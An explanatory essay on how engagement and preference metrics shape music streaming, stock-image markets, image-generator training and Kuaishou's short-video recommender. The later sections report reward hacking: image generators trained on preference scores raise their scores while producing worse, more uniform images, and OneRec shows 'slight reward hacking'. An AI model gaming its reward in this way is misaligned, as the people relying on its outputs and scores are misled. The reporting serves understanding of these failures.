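Engagement mostly decides who gets attention on Facebook and X, but on music streaming services it also decides who gets paid. Services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer let subscribers play almost any song for a monthly fee. They divide most of the money among rights holders, mainly record labels, according to how often people play each song. Musicians therefore have a direct financial reason to shape their songs around what the service counts.

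### How a play becomes a payment

Spotify counts a play once it has lasted more than 30 seconds. Schnidman (2025), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, an economic study of the service, gives the formula for dividing each month's money:

song's share = paid plays of the song ÷ paid plays of all songs

Rights holders receive about 65% of Spotify's revenue, according to press reports. If two subscribers pay $10 each, rights holders therefore receive $13. Suppose one subscriber plays 90 songs by various artists and the other plays 10 songs, all by one folk band. Under the present rule, the band gets $1.30 because it has 10% of the paid plays, although its fan contributed $6.50 of the $13. People who leave music on all day thus direct money that other subscribers paid. Under a "user-centric" system, each subscriber's fee would go only to the artists that subscriber played, and the band would get the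 whole $6.50.

The formula also ignores song length. Quartz notes that Kanye West's five-minute "All of the Lights" and two-minute "I Love It" earn the same amount per play. An hour of five-minute songs produces 12 paid plays, compared with 30 for two-minute songs. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) similarly notes that a fan who spends 12 minutes on one artist may bring in more money if the artist has recorded four three-minute songs instead of three four-minute ones.

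The incentive to shorten songs has limits. A listener who plays a song once and moves on to another artist generates one payment, however long the song is. And because subscriptions largely fix the amount of money available, artists gain nothing over one another if they all shorten their songs.

Recommendations give artists another reason to keep songs short. According to reporting that Schnidman cites, Spotify's recommendation system rewards songs users finish and penalises songs they abandon. A Grammy-winning producer said that "all your songs have to be under three minutes and 15 seconds", according to Newser's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

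Finishing a song is a reasonable proxy for liking it, but this measure favours short songs. Suppose that 5% of the remaining listeners skip during every 30 seconds of any song. Then 81% will finish a two-minute song, but only 66% will finish an equally liked four-minute one. Schnidman's analysis of Spotify sessions from the summer of 2018 fits this pattern. The length of a recommended song made almost no difference to whether people played it long enough for it to earn money. But a song 1 minute 48 seconds longer than average had about 20% lower odds of being played to the end. Listeners finished only 34% of the songs they were played, so artists had plenty of room to raise their completion rates.

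A song's opening matters most, because a listener who leaves after 25 seconds earns the artist nothing. Montecchio, Roy and Pachet (2019) found in *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* that the moments when people skip follow a song's musical structure. The pattern differs from song to song but stays the same across groups of listeners, so an artist who could see it would know at which passages people tend to skip.

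The clearest adaptation to the 30-second rule came from people who upload recordings of rain and white noise. Complete Music Update (2023) described how they cut the noise into 31-second tracks and joined them in playlists. Playing one through eight hours of sleep would generate 929 paid plays, compared with 160 for three-minute songs. Spotify responded by raising the minimum length for noise tracks to two minutes and paying less for each play. Fortune (2023) quoted Spotify's explanation that two minutes of noise would now produce one paid play instead of four.

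On 1 April 2024, Spotify also stopped paying for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify's royalty model* (2024). The rule makes it less profitable to give thousands of tracks a few fake plays each. But it also takes money from real musicians with small audiences and gives it to those with larger ones, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* (2024).

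### Shorter intros, faster songs

Popular music has changed as these incentives would suggest. *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (Léveillé Gauvin, 2018) analysed 303 singles that reached the US top ten between 1986 and 2015. It measured each song's tempo, the number of words in its title, the time before the voice enters and before the singer mentions the title, and how much the lyrics focus on the singer. Léveillé Gauvin expected songs to have become better at grabbing attention, since listeners had far more music to choose from and could easily skip any of it.

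Introductions changed the most. *Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (Crane, 2017), a university press release on the study, reports that intros averaged more than 20 seconds in the mid-1980s and about 5 seconds by the end of the period, a drop of 78%. Tempo rose by about 8%. Titles became shorter and were sung about 18% sooner after the vocals began. Only the focus on the singer showed no clear trend.

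In Starship's "Nothing's Gonna Stop Us Now" (1987), the singing starts after about 22 seconds, and the title is first sung more than a minute in. Spotify counts a play only after 30 seconds, so it would not count a listener who stopped 7 seconds into the singing. Maroon 5's "Sugar" (2015) has an intro half as long, and its title is sung within 40 seconds.

Hit Songs Deconstructed, a company that analyses chart music, puts the average intro of a top-ten hit from 2016 to September 2021 at 14 seconds. It may define an intro differently from the study that produced the 5-second figure, so that figure is better evidence of a trend within the study than of how long a typical intro now lasts.

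Léveillé Gauvin then tested whether attention-grabbing songs do better. He paired 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular ones by the same artists and compared them on the same five features. If listeners preferred short intros and early hooks, the popular songs should have had shorter intros and earlier hooks, but the data supported none of his hypotheses. This weakens his explanation that attention-grabbing songs survive and others disappear, but doesn't rule it out. Artists who had already adapted would probably write all their songs in the new style, leaving little difference within each pair.

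### How much of this did streaming cause?

Spotify opened in the United States in 2011, so 25 of the 30 years in Léveillé Gauvin's study came before it. He told Crane that he believed streaming contributed to the changes but could not explain all of them. He noted that compact discs had already made skipping much easier than it was on vinyl or cassette. *Catering to the impatient digital listener* (2024) extended his measurements to 2020 and added Spotify's top-ten songs from 2016 onwards. Most of the trends continued, but the study found "only weak evidence" that Spotify had sped them up.

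Short songs are also much older than streaming. *Why Songs Seem Shorter* (Chien, 2025) gives an average song length of about 2 minutes 30 seconds for the early to mid twentieth century, when a 78 rpm record sounded best with only three to five minutes of music per side. The average reached 4 minutes 14 seconds in the 1990s, when a CD could hold 74 minutes. By 2024 songs on Spotify's charts averaged about 3 minutes, roughly 30 seconds less than in 2019. The music journalist Charlie Harding suggests other reasons for the recent fall, including the influence of hip-hop and home recording software that encourages building songs around a loop. Some of the biggest hits also lack the short intro that streaming is supposed to reward. "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd, the most streamed song in Spotify's history when Chien wrote, has an intro of almost 30 seconds.

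Schnidman tries to separate these influences. He first uses a regression on songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1940 and 2022 to estimate how average length changed when each new technology arrived. Length fell by about 12 seconds with the arrival of streaming, and by a further 24 with Spotify's adoption of a recommendation system in 2015. But it also fell by about 21 seconds with the arrival of digital downloads, even though download stores paid for each sale, however often the buyer played the song. The estimate for each technology includes the effects of everything else that changed after it arrived, and Schnidman says the method does not establish cause.

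His main analysis is a simulation with three steps. A label decides whether a song's expected income justifies the cost of releasing it. The recommendation system then favours songs that people are likely to finish. Finally, each listener plays the song long enough for it to count as a stream, skips it or logs off. Schnidman used the 2018 sessions to estimate how listeners and the system behave. He then replaced the recommendations with random ones and calculated which songs would still be worth releasing.

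The latest version of *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) finds that songs would be 8 seconds longer on average under random recommendations. The August 2025 version put the difference at 33 seconds, but that figure seems to come from an unsuitable comparison. In that version, 274 of 1,053 songs became unprofitable under random recommendations. These averaged 184 seconds and the songs that stayed profitable averaged 217, a difference of 33 seconds. But all 1,053 songs averaged about 208 seconds, so removing the 274 unprofitable songs would raise the average by only about 9 seconds.

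The best available estimate of the effect of personalised recommendations is probably a few seconds, but it is rough. The estimated cost of releasing a song that enters Spotify's Top 200 rose from $170,000 to $1.9 million between the two versions. The simulation also keeps the 30-second rule in every scenario, so it can't show the effect of paying per play. And it treats each song's length as fixed before the label decides whether to release it, although music executives have said they changed their songs to suit the system.

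Listeners don't seem to have wanted shorter songs. Schnidman studied Spotify's American charts from 2017 to 2021 and found that tastes had shifted very slightly towards longer ones.

The simulation also suggests that recommendations have been good for listeners overall, since consumer welfare would be about 2% lower if recommendations were random. But Schnidman infers welfare from what people play and skip (revealed preference), so the simulation could not detect when people kept playing music they did not much value.

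### Popularity and luck

Schnidman also simulates a service that recommends songs purely by popularity. A few songs become far more profitable, many others are no longer worth releasing, and consumer welfare falls by about 5%. His simulated listeners decide for themselves whether they like a song, but real listeners may also be influenced by knowing that other people like it.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested that influence in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with teenagers. Participants could play any song, rate it from one to five stars and download it.

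The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight parallel worlds, where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could in effect run the same market eight times. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

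Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. The popular songs took a larger share of downloads in the eight worlds than in the independent group, and their share was larger still when the page ranked songs by downloads. Seeing others' choices also made success less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th in the independent group, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result between those extremes was possible.

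A few early downloads, possibly by chance, drew attention to a song and led to more downloads. A song's chart position therefore reflects the chart's earlier influence on listeners as well as their tastes. The same applies to a ranking model that learns from plays, because people can play only songs they have come across. Neither a better prediction method nor more data from one world would show how a song might have done in the other seven worlds.

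The experiment probably overstates the effect for established artists, whose fans look for them by name. In the Spotify sessions that Schnidman analysed, people chose 66% of songs from their own collections or by searching, and algorithmic playlists and radio supplied only 18%. Personalised recommendations also differ from a single public chart. Schnidman reviews conflicting research, including simulations in which recommendations steer everyone towards the same hits and an iTunes study in which they widened people's listening.

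In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. People downloaded less music overall. Many of the falsely promoted songs became more popular, although the very best songs recovered over time. False popularity can therefore bring a song real listeners, which gives dishonest promoters a reason to buy fake plays even if the service pays no royalties on them.

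### Background music made to order

A play is weaker evidence of what someone likes when they are barely listening. People who put on a playlist to study or fall asleep seldom skip, so almost any unobtrusive track will pass 30 seconds and play to the end. Spotify also has a financial interest in which tracks fill those playlists, because it can pay less for some than for others.

The journalist Liz Pelly reported in Harper's Magazine in December 2024, and in her book *Mood Machine* (2025), that Spotify acted on that interest through a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Her sources included former employees and internal documents. Production companies commissioned background music from session musicians and released it under invented artist names, and Spotify obtained it on terms that improved its profit margins. A team at Spotify tracked how much of this music appeared on its playlists.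 According to Pelly, by 2023 more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus", "Cocktail Jazz" and "Deep Sleep", consisted almost entirely of it.

Musicians told Pelly that they received a flat fee for each track and gave up most of their rights to it. One jazz player described being sent links to existing playlists to use as models and recording tracks quickly, usually in a single take. The most common feedback was to play more simply. The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter had found in 2022 that about 20 songwriters wrote the music released under more than 500 artist names on the service.

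Spotify had rejected earlier accusations in 2017, saying it had never created "fake" artists, owned no rights in the music and paid royalties on every track. In response to Pelly, it denied encouraging staff to add the cheaper music to playlists and denied that its playlist editors were unhappy about the programme. Much of her account is consistent with these replies. Spotify could license all its music from outside companies, as it says, and still pay some of them less. Whether managers pressed editors to use the music is harder to settle, because former employees say they did and the company denies it.

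Pelly's reporting fits a theoretical model by the economists Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin, which Schnidman summarises. The model predicts that a platform will steer people towards songs with lower royalties even when other songs would suit them better. Someone asleep presumably loses little from this. The ambient and jazz musicians who used to fill those playlists lose more, because the cheaper tracks take their places and part of their share of plays. People made the music Pelly describes in studios, but programs that generate a finished song from a written description have since made such music far cheaper to produce.

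### Generated songs on Deezer

The best public figures on generated music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that began scanning uploads in January 2025. Its software looks for the usually inaudible traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in recordings. Deezer says the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. The counts below cover only tracks made entirely by AI and come from Deezer's announcements, as reported by StereoNET (2026), Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

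| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| June 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, so AI-generated music seems to have added to what people were already uploading without replacing much of it. Deezer announced in July 2026 that AI tracks now made up more than half of daily uploads.

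Few people listen to AI-generated tracks. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), these tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Fraudulent plays typically come from bots, which can generate paid plays for tracks that nobody wants to hear. If 85% is typical, plays of AI-generated tracks by real listeners make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

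Songs that cost little to make help this kind of fraud because an uploader can spread fake plays over many tracks, so that none looks suspiciously popular. Even so, most fraud on Deezer doesn't involve AI music. If fraud makes up 8% of all streams, the same figures imply that generated tracks account for between a tenth and a third of it. Deezer removes the fraudulent plays it detects before dividing the money. Since July it has also said it will take down AI tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody has streamed for six months.

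Generated music accounts for about half of uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams. This comparison may understate its popularity, because new uploads compete with all earlier recorded music and most new human tracks also get few plays. Comparing its share of streams with its share of the catalogue is fairer. Deezer identified 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) puts the catalogue at 120 million songs. If most of those tracks were still available, they would make up about 11% of the catalogue, several times their share of streams.

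Deezer also keeps generated tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, which it says is why they get so few streams. So far, these tracks have been more useful for gaming the stream counts that determine payments than for attracting listeners, but Deezer makes them hard to find. Its figures don't show how they would do if the ranking model treated them like other songs.

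People may not notice when a song is AI-generated. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in 2025, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, the 3% who passed were fewer than the 12.5% expected from random guessing, perhaps because people tended to assume that the AI songs were made by humans.

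Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which people's stated interest in AI music fell between May and November, though about a third were indifferent. Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), says that users will be able to hide generated music from search results before the end of the year. By August, Deezer had excluded more than 42 million such tracks from recommendations. Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly generated music on 15 July 2026, as 404 Media reported, and Bandcamp bans it.

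The second Ipsos survey, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what happens on services without Deezer's policy. It found that 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated tracks (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer then checked the playlists that more than 53,000 people had brought from other services when they joined in October. Nearly 57% of these people had at least one fully generated track.

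The two percentages describe different groups, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical, so the percentages don't show how many people are mistaken. A single generated track is also enough for someone to be counted in the 57%. If everyone's playlists held 1,000 songs chosen independently, that figure would require fewer than one song in 1,000 to be generated. Still, bots can't fully explain these tracks' presence, since they were in the playlists of people who took the trouble to move their music to a new service. Some will have saved a song because they liked it, while others may have let it play in the background without wondering who made it, and a service that counts plays would record both as the same success.

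## Image and art markets

Streaming services infer people's taste in music from what they listen to. Artists can also ask people what they like, as the Russian-born artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid did in the 1990s. Dia Art Foundation's *Komar + Melamid* explains that they wanted to know what a true "people's" art would look like, so they had a marketing firm survey Americans about painting. According to the essay *Poll Stars*, the questions covered subjects, colours, sizes, brushstrokes, sharp angles and curves. The pair then painted a "Most Wanted" and a "Most Unwanted" picture based on the answers.

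America's "most wanted" painting, based on a survey of people's tastes, was a landscape about the size of a dishwasher. Image Object Text's *What would you choose?* (2012) notes that 49% of the 1,001 people surveyed preferred scenes with lakes, rivers or oceans. The Attic's *ART BY POPULAR DEMAND* recounts that one critic called the painting "so dull, so predictable" when it went on show in Manhattan in 1994. But New York gallery-goers weren't the people surveyed, so their scorn doesn't show that most Americans would have disliked it.

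Komar and Melamid had expected Americans to have diverse tastes, but they told a reader in an exchange archived on Rhizome that the poll contradicted this. But people can agree about separate features without agreeing about a picture. Suppose 60% of people like each of six features, and liking one has no bearing on liking another. A painting that combines all six would then fully suit only about 5% of people. Real tastes go together to some extent, which would raise the figure, but we can't tell by how much from the totals for each question.

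### A marketplace that admitted generated images

Businesses and journalists often license stock images, ready-made pictures for articles and advertisements. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock-image marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would let artists sell AI-generated images. Artists had to label these images and could not sell them in categories devoted to real brands, because the marketplace feared copyright problems there.

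That exception gave the researchers a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market, covering about 3.3 million images in total, and compared keywords such as "tennis ball" with brand names such as Starbucks. If both groups had followed similar trends before the policy and only the first group's trend changed afterwards, the policy probably caused the change. The marketplace charged the same price for every image throughout, so price cuts can't explain the results. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the latest estimates.

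| Outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Sales grew less than the supply of images, so each new image became less likely to sell. Some artists reacted before the marketplace began to accept generated images. In the 2025 version of the study, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 16% in the six months between the announcement and the change.

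In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam measured image quality using a model trained on sales from before the policy to predict which images would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model would pick the one that had sold about 72% of the time. A rise in this measure means that new images looked more like those that used to sell, but not necessarily that they were better pictures.

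The two versions also describe variety differently. The 2025 version reported that generated images made the marketplace more varied, while the 2026 abstract describes them as "heavily concentrated" and says this may limit their value. These descriptions can both be true, since plots in the earlier version show generated images occupying areas that few older images had reached, then crowding those areas with similar pictures. Artists who didn't use AI moved into niches.

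### More pictures, fewer new ideas per picture

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million works on one of the largest sites where artists share their work. They identified about 5,800 artists who had started using image generators, and found that these artists increased their output by 25% compared with artists who hadn't. Favourites take the place of sales on such a site, and by the sixth month viewers favourited the adopters' works on about 3% of views, up from 2%.

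Artists chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so during a burst of enthusiasm that would have raised their output anyway. Zhou and Lee checked for this in several ways and got similar results.

Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of each work's subject and visual style separately, by how far it differed from other works. The average work by an adopter became less novel in subject, but the most novel works became even more novel. Average and peak novelty both fell in visual style. They suggest that artists were settling on a preferred look, helped by formulaic prompts and by add-on models that reproduce a particular style. Favourites rose during the same period, so a site that judged its success by favourites per view would have recorded only an improvement.

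Greater volume can explain how average novelty fell while the best works became more original. Suppose an artist makes 20 works a month, of which 10% break new ground. If a generator doubles the output but lowers the rate to 7%, the number of original works rises from 2 to 2.8. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied 31,076 artists and found that those who used AI produced a larger number of novel works in total, but a smaller share of what they posted was novel. The researchers found no sign that AI helped them beyond letting them make more. It also spread the most novel works more evenly among its users. The top tenth of contributors who adopted AI made nearly 35% of these works before the tools appeared and about 23% by the end of 2023.

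### Training a generator on votes

Image generators also learn from people's choices. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Arena Intelligence, which ranks AI models by public vote. A user sees two images made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. The researchers collected about 5 million such votes and trained a reward model, which scores images by predicted human approval. Chatbot developers use reward models for text in a similar way.

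The reward model learns from the votes through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that image A beats image B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an image one point ahead has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the votes as well as possible. The generator then produces a batch of images for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training step makes the generator more likely to produce images like the high-scoring ones. After many rounds, the generator's typical image scores much higher.

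When Ban and colleagues trained an image generator on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. This is over-optimisation, as in the two-selves model of engagement. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) had already reported an abrupt case with an older reward model. After about 160 training steps, the images became severely over-saturated while their scores kept rising.

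Ban and colleagues used another AI model to compare images from before and after training. A 50% win rate for the later images would mean no improvement. After training on the team's preference score alone, the generator FLUX.2-dev had a win rate of 51%. Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, had a win rate of 27%, so the training had made it considerably worse. Both figures come from the best point in the training run.

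The trained generators tended to add generic decoration and leave out things the prompt had asked for, and they sometimes inserted garbled text. Their images also became more photorealistic. When asked for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish illustrator of children's books, the trained FLUX.2-dev produced something close to a photograph.

### Glossy, bright and alike

Training on preference scores can also make a generator's images more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the generator FLUX.1-dev before and after training with a common method, Flow-GRPO. The comparison used 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, artistic styles, layouts and lighting.

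| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Variation in layout | 0.563 | 0.389 |
| Variation in light and tone | 0.408 | 0.168 |
| Identity score (lower means more varied faces) | 0.280 | 0.391 |

The preference score rose by 18% while the range of styles fell by three-quarters. The trained generator produced nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and applied its usual style to images that should have been dark or black and white. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to the reward model, which rated smooth, glossy pictures more highly than people would.

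Even a reward model that predicted votes perfectly could reduce variety. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) points out that training scores each image on its own, so it does not reward a generator for making its images differ from one another. Suppose 51% of voters prefer a glossy picture and 49% a matt one. The Bradley–Terry scores differ by only 0.04, but a generator trained solely to maximise its score would make every picture glossy. The minority preference would disappear from the output, much as minority tastes could vanish from recommendations in Haupt's model.

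Some developers remove disagreement even earlier. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, examined HPSv3, a widely used reward model. Its makers trained it only on pairs of images where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, and almost 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40. HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15.

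The comparison with Munch is not very informative, since HPSv3 wasn't designed to judge the history of art. Guo and colleagues ran a better test, using prompts for deliberately unattractive pictures. For a prompt specifying poor lighting and visual noise, HPSv3 gave a score of 0.17 to an image that followed the instructions and 11.56 to a conventional image that didn't. A generator trained on those scores would learn to ignore such requests.

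Developers also use similar scorers to select training images, so these scorers can shape a generator before this stage. The image company Krea, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), found that one popular scorer, LAION Aesthetics, gave higher scores to bright images and to those with women, blurry backgrounds or soft textures. Krea helped to build a generator with a more distinctive style. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes this generator as matching closed commercial models in tests of human preference. If so, a model can avoid the standard look without doing worse in such tests.

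### Repairing the score

Developers can reduce these side effects by correcting the reward model's bias before training with it. When Chen and colleagues did this, their generator had a higher preference score (0.343) and a wider range of styles (0.253) than the original. Combining several scores is less reliable. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this only partly prevents generators from exploiting the scores.

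Ban and colleagues combined their preference score with checklists. An AI model checks whether each image contains what the prompt specifies and, if the prompt is strict, whether it contains anything extra. Other checks look for known tricks, such as unwanted photorealism. An image that fails one of these checks loses any advantage from its preference score, but an image that passes gets no bonus. When the researchers added a bonus for passing, the win rate fell from 63% to 53%, possibly because the generator had another target to exploit.

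The researchers' final, repaired version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's public leaderboard, enough to win about 60% of votes against the original. But votes between two images can't show whether many images from the same model would look alike, and the checks cover only tricks that the researchers had already noticed.

### Sameness without votes

Generated images can also converge when nobody is optimising them for approval. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to LLaVA, which describes images. The generator made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the generator made the next picture from that description alone. The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts, at seven levels of randomness.

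The original subjects soon disappeared. One run began with a prime minister studying plans for a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The 700 runs finished in about 12 groups of stock scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and cities at night, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". The number depends on the grouping method, since they found 15 to 20 groups when they analysed most levels of randomness separately. Other combinations of models also settled on generic scenes.

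Human preference did not drive this result, since nobody voted or clicked on anything in the loop and neither model was learning from it. Hintze suspects the training data caused the result, because "the common denominator in those images is what we take pictures of", quoted in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. A generic-looking image alone therefore doesn't show that preference training went wrong. The before-and-after comparison by Chen and colleagues is better evidence, because it starts with a model that already has whatever habits it learned from its data.

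### Who gained from cheaper images

Generated images cost less to make, but prices were fixed on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, so buyers got more choice rather than lower prices. The wider choice probably did benefit them. Buyers there search for a particular picture and spend part of a paid allowance on it, so a sale is stronger evidence of value than a click. Sales grew proportionally more in small markets, where buyers had little choice before.

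Generated images also came closest to replacing all other images in small markets. Artists who did not use AI fared better in markets for pictures of people, possibly because the marketplace requires a legal release for any human likeness. Across the marketplace, the number of these artists and the sales of their images fell by about the same proportion. Those who stayed may therefore have sold about as much each as before, and those who left may have lost the most, although some of the missing artists may have switched to AI.

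In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found similar losses on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who didn't rely on AI posted less and got less attention from viewers. Comic artists suffered less, because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. Kim and colleagues also report that the illustrators most exposed to AI began avoiding tags common on generated images and drew characters from a wider range of franchises, much as stock artists responded to AI competition by moving into niches.

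Buyers so far seem to gain more from the extra choice than they lose from the sameness, since they can pass over images they don't want. Artists who avoid AI have borne much of the harm, and their departure could eventually affect buyers too. As Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business, generators learn from human work: "Those human outputs become the inputs." If fewer people make original images, later generators will have less new work to learn from. None of these studies covers enough years to measure that effect.

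## Short-video feeds with larger ranking models and generated video

Arena's image generators learned from votes that people cast on purpose. Short-video apps have far more behaviour to learn from, because the next clip starts by itself and the app records how long the viewer watches each one. *KuaiRand* (2022) reports that Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video apps, had more than 300 million daily users, who spent an average of 128 minutes a day on it. At 30 seconds a clip, the average user would produce about 256 records of watching or skipping every day.

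The models that rank short videos are growing larger and learning from longer user histories, and AI video generators can supply the feeds with clips that nobody filmed.

### How OneRec chooses a video

Most feeds narrow down the possible items in stages, starting with a quick, rough model and ending with a slower, more accurate one. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou replaced these stages with a single model for about a quarter of its requests. OneRec learns to predict the next video from a person's viewing history, much as a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text.

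Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for each to have its own token, so its software gives every video three codes, from general to specific. The codes depend on the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and pictures, and on which other videos appeal to the same people. In the basic version, each code has 8,192 possible values, which allows about 550 billion combinations. Similar videos share codes, so the model can apply what it has learned about old videos to new ones.

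To make a recommendation, OneRec takes in the user's age and gender, the last 20 videos they watched, 256 videos they responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 more. The history includes how long the person watched each video and whether they liked, shared or commented on it. The model then produces three codes, one after another, and the software looks up the matching video among those that people have already uploaded. Engineers call such systems "generative" because they generate the codes.

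Training begins with predicting which videos people went on to watch. This mostly teaches the model to imitate the old system, since people could watch only what that system had shown them. Kuaishou then uses reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn high scores. For 1% of users, the model proposes 512 videos each, and a reward model scores every proposal by how the user would probably respond. Training then adjusts the chance of each video according to its advantage:

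advantage = (video's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The model becomes more likely to recommend videos with a positive advantage and less likely to recommend the rest. X multiplies its predictions by weights that are mostly the same for everyone. Kuaishou's reward model instead learns how to combine clicks, likes, long views and other responses for each person, so nobody could publish a single list of points for a like or a comment. Engineers still decide how much each response counts when they train the reward model.

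### What the reward model changed

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of its traffic. One group saw the model's own recommendations. For another group, the reward model also picked the best of the videos that OneRec proposed. These are the results for the main Kuaishou app:

| Change compared with the old system | OneRec alone | OneRec with reward model picking |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
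| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, time in the app rose by 1.24% when the reward model made the selections. For someone who spends 128 minutes a day on Kuaishou, a 0.54% increase is about 41 seconds. If all 400 million daily users of the two apps spent that much longer, the total would be roughly 4.6 million extra hours a day.

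OneRec alone only matched the old system on time spent, so nearly all of the gain depended on using the reward model to select the final videos. The larger model mattered because it supplied good candidates at a low running cost, which Kuaishou puts at 10.6% of the old system's.

The test also measured continued use over seven days, which rose by 0.05% on Kuaishou and 0.08% on Kuaishou Lite. Both increases were statistically significant, and this measure is hard to change in a week. Time spent rose about ten times as much, but people can stay longer on impulse without wanting to return, so the results don't show how much of the extra time they were glad to have spent.

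Other tests show that the results depend heavily on how the reward is defined. In one set, the team rewarded only the predicted chance that somebody would view a video. One version raised watch time by 5.2% over the old system, but people viewed 15% fewer videos, so they spent about 24% longer on each. They may have found more videos worth finishing, or the system may have shifted towards longer ones. The reward explains only part of the drop in views, because the model had already reduced them by nearly 13% without reinforcement learning. The team warned that gains in viewing time do not necessarily mean better recommendations. With the team's broader reward, all three measures rose, though each by less than 1%.

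In the same set of tests, the team changed the training so that the model learned from its own latest proposals. The predicted reward rose by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team blamed a poorly defined reward, "leading to slight reward hacking". This is an early form of the over-optimisation that Ban and colleagues found in image generators. The goal that stopped improving here, time in the app, is itself only a proxy.

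OneRec also favoured content farms, which mainly repost and clip other people's videos. Without extra filters, these farms got a significantly larger share of views than under the old system. Kuaishou then multiplied the reward for their videos by a number below 1 whenever their share passed a set limit. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. So at least some of the system's promotion of these videos had not even increased engagement. Engineers could correct this with one change to the reward, but only after they noticed the problem.

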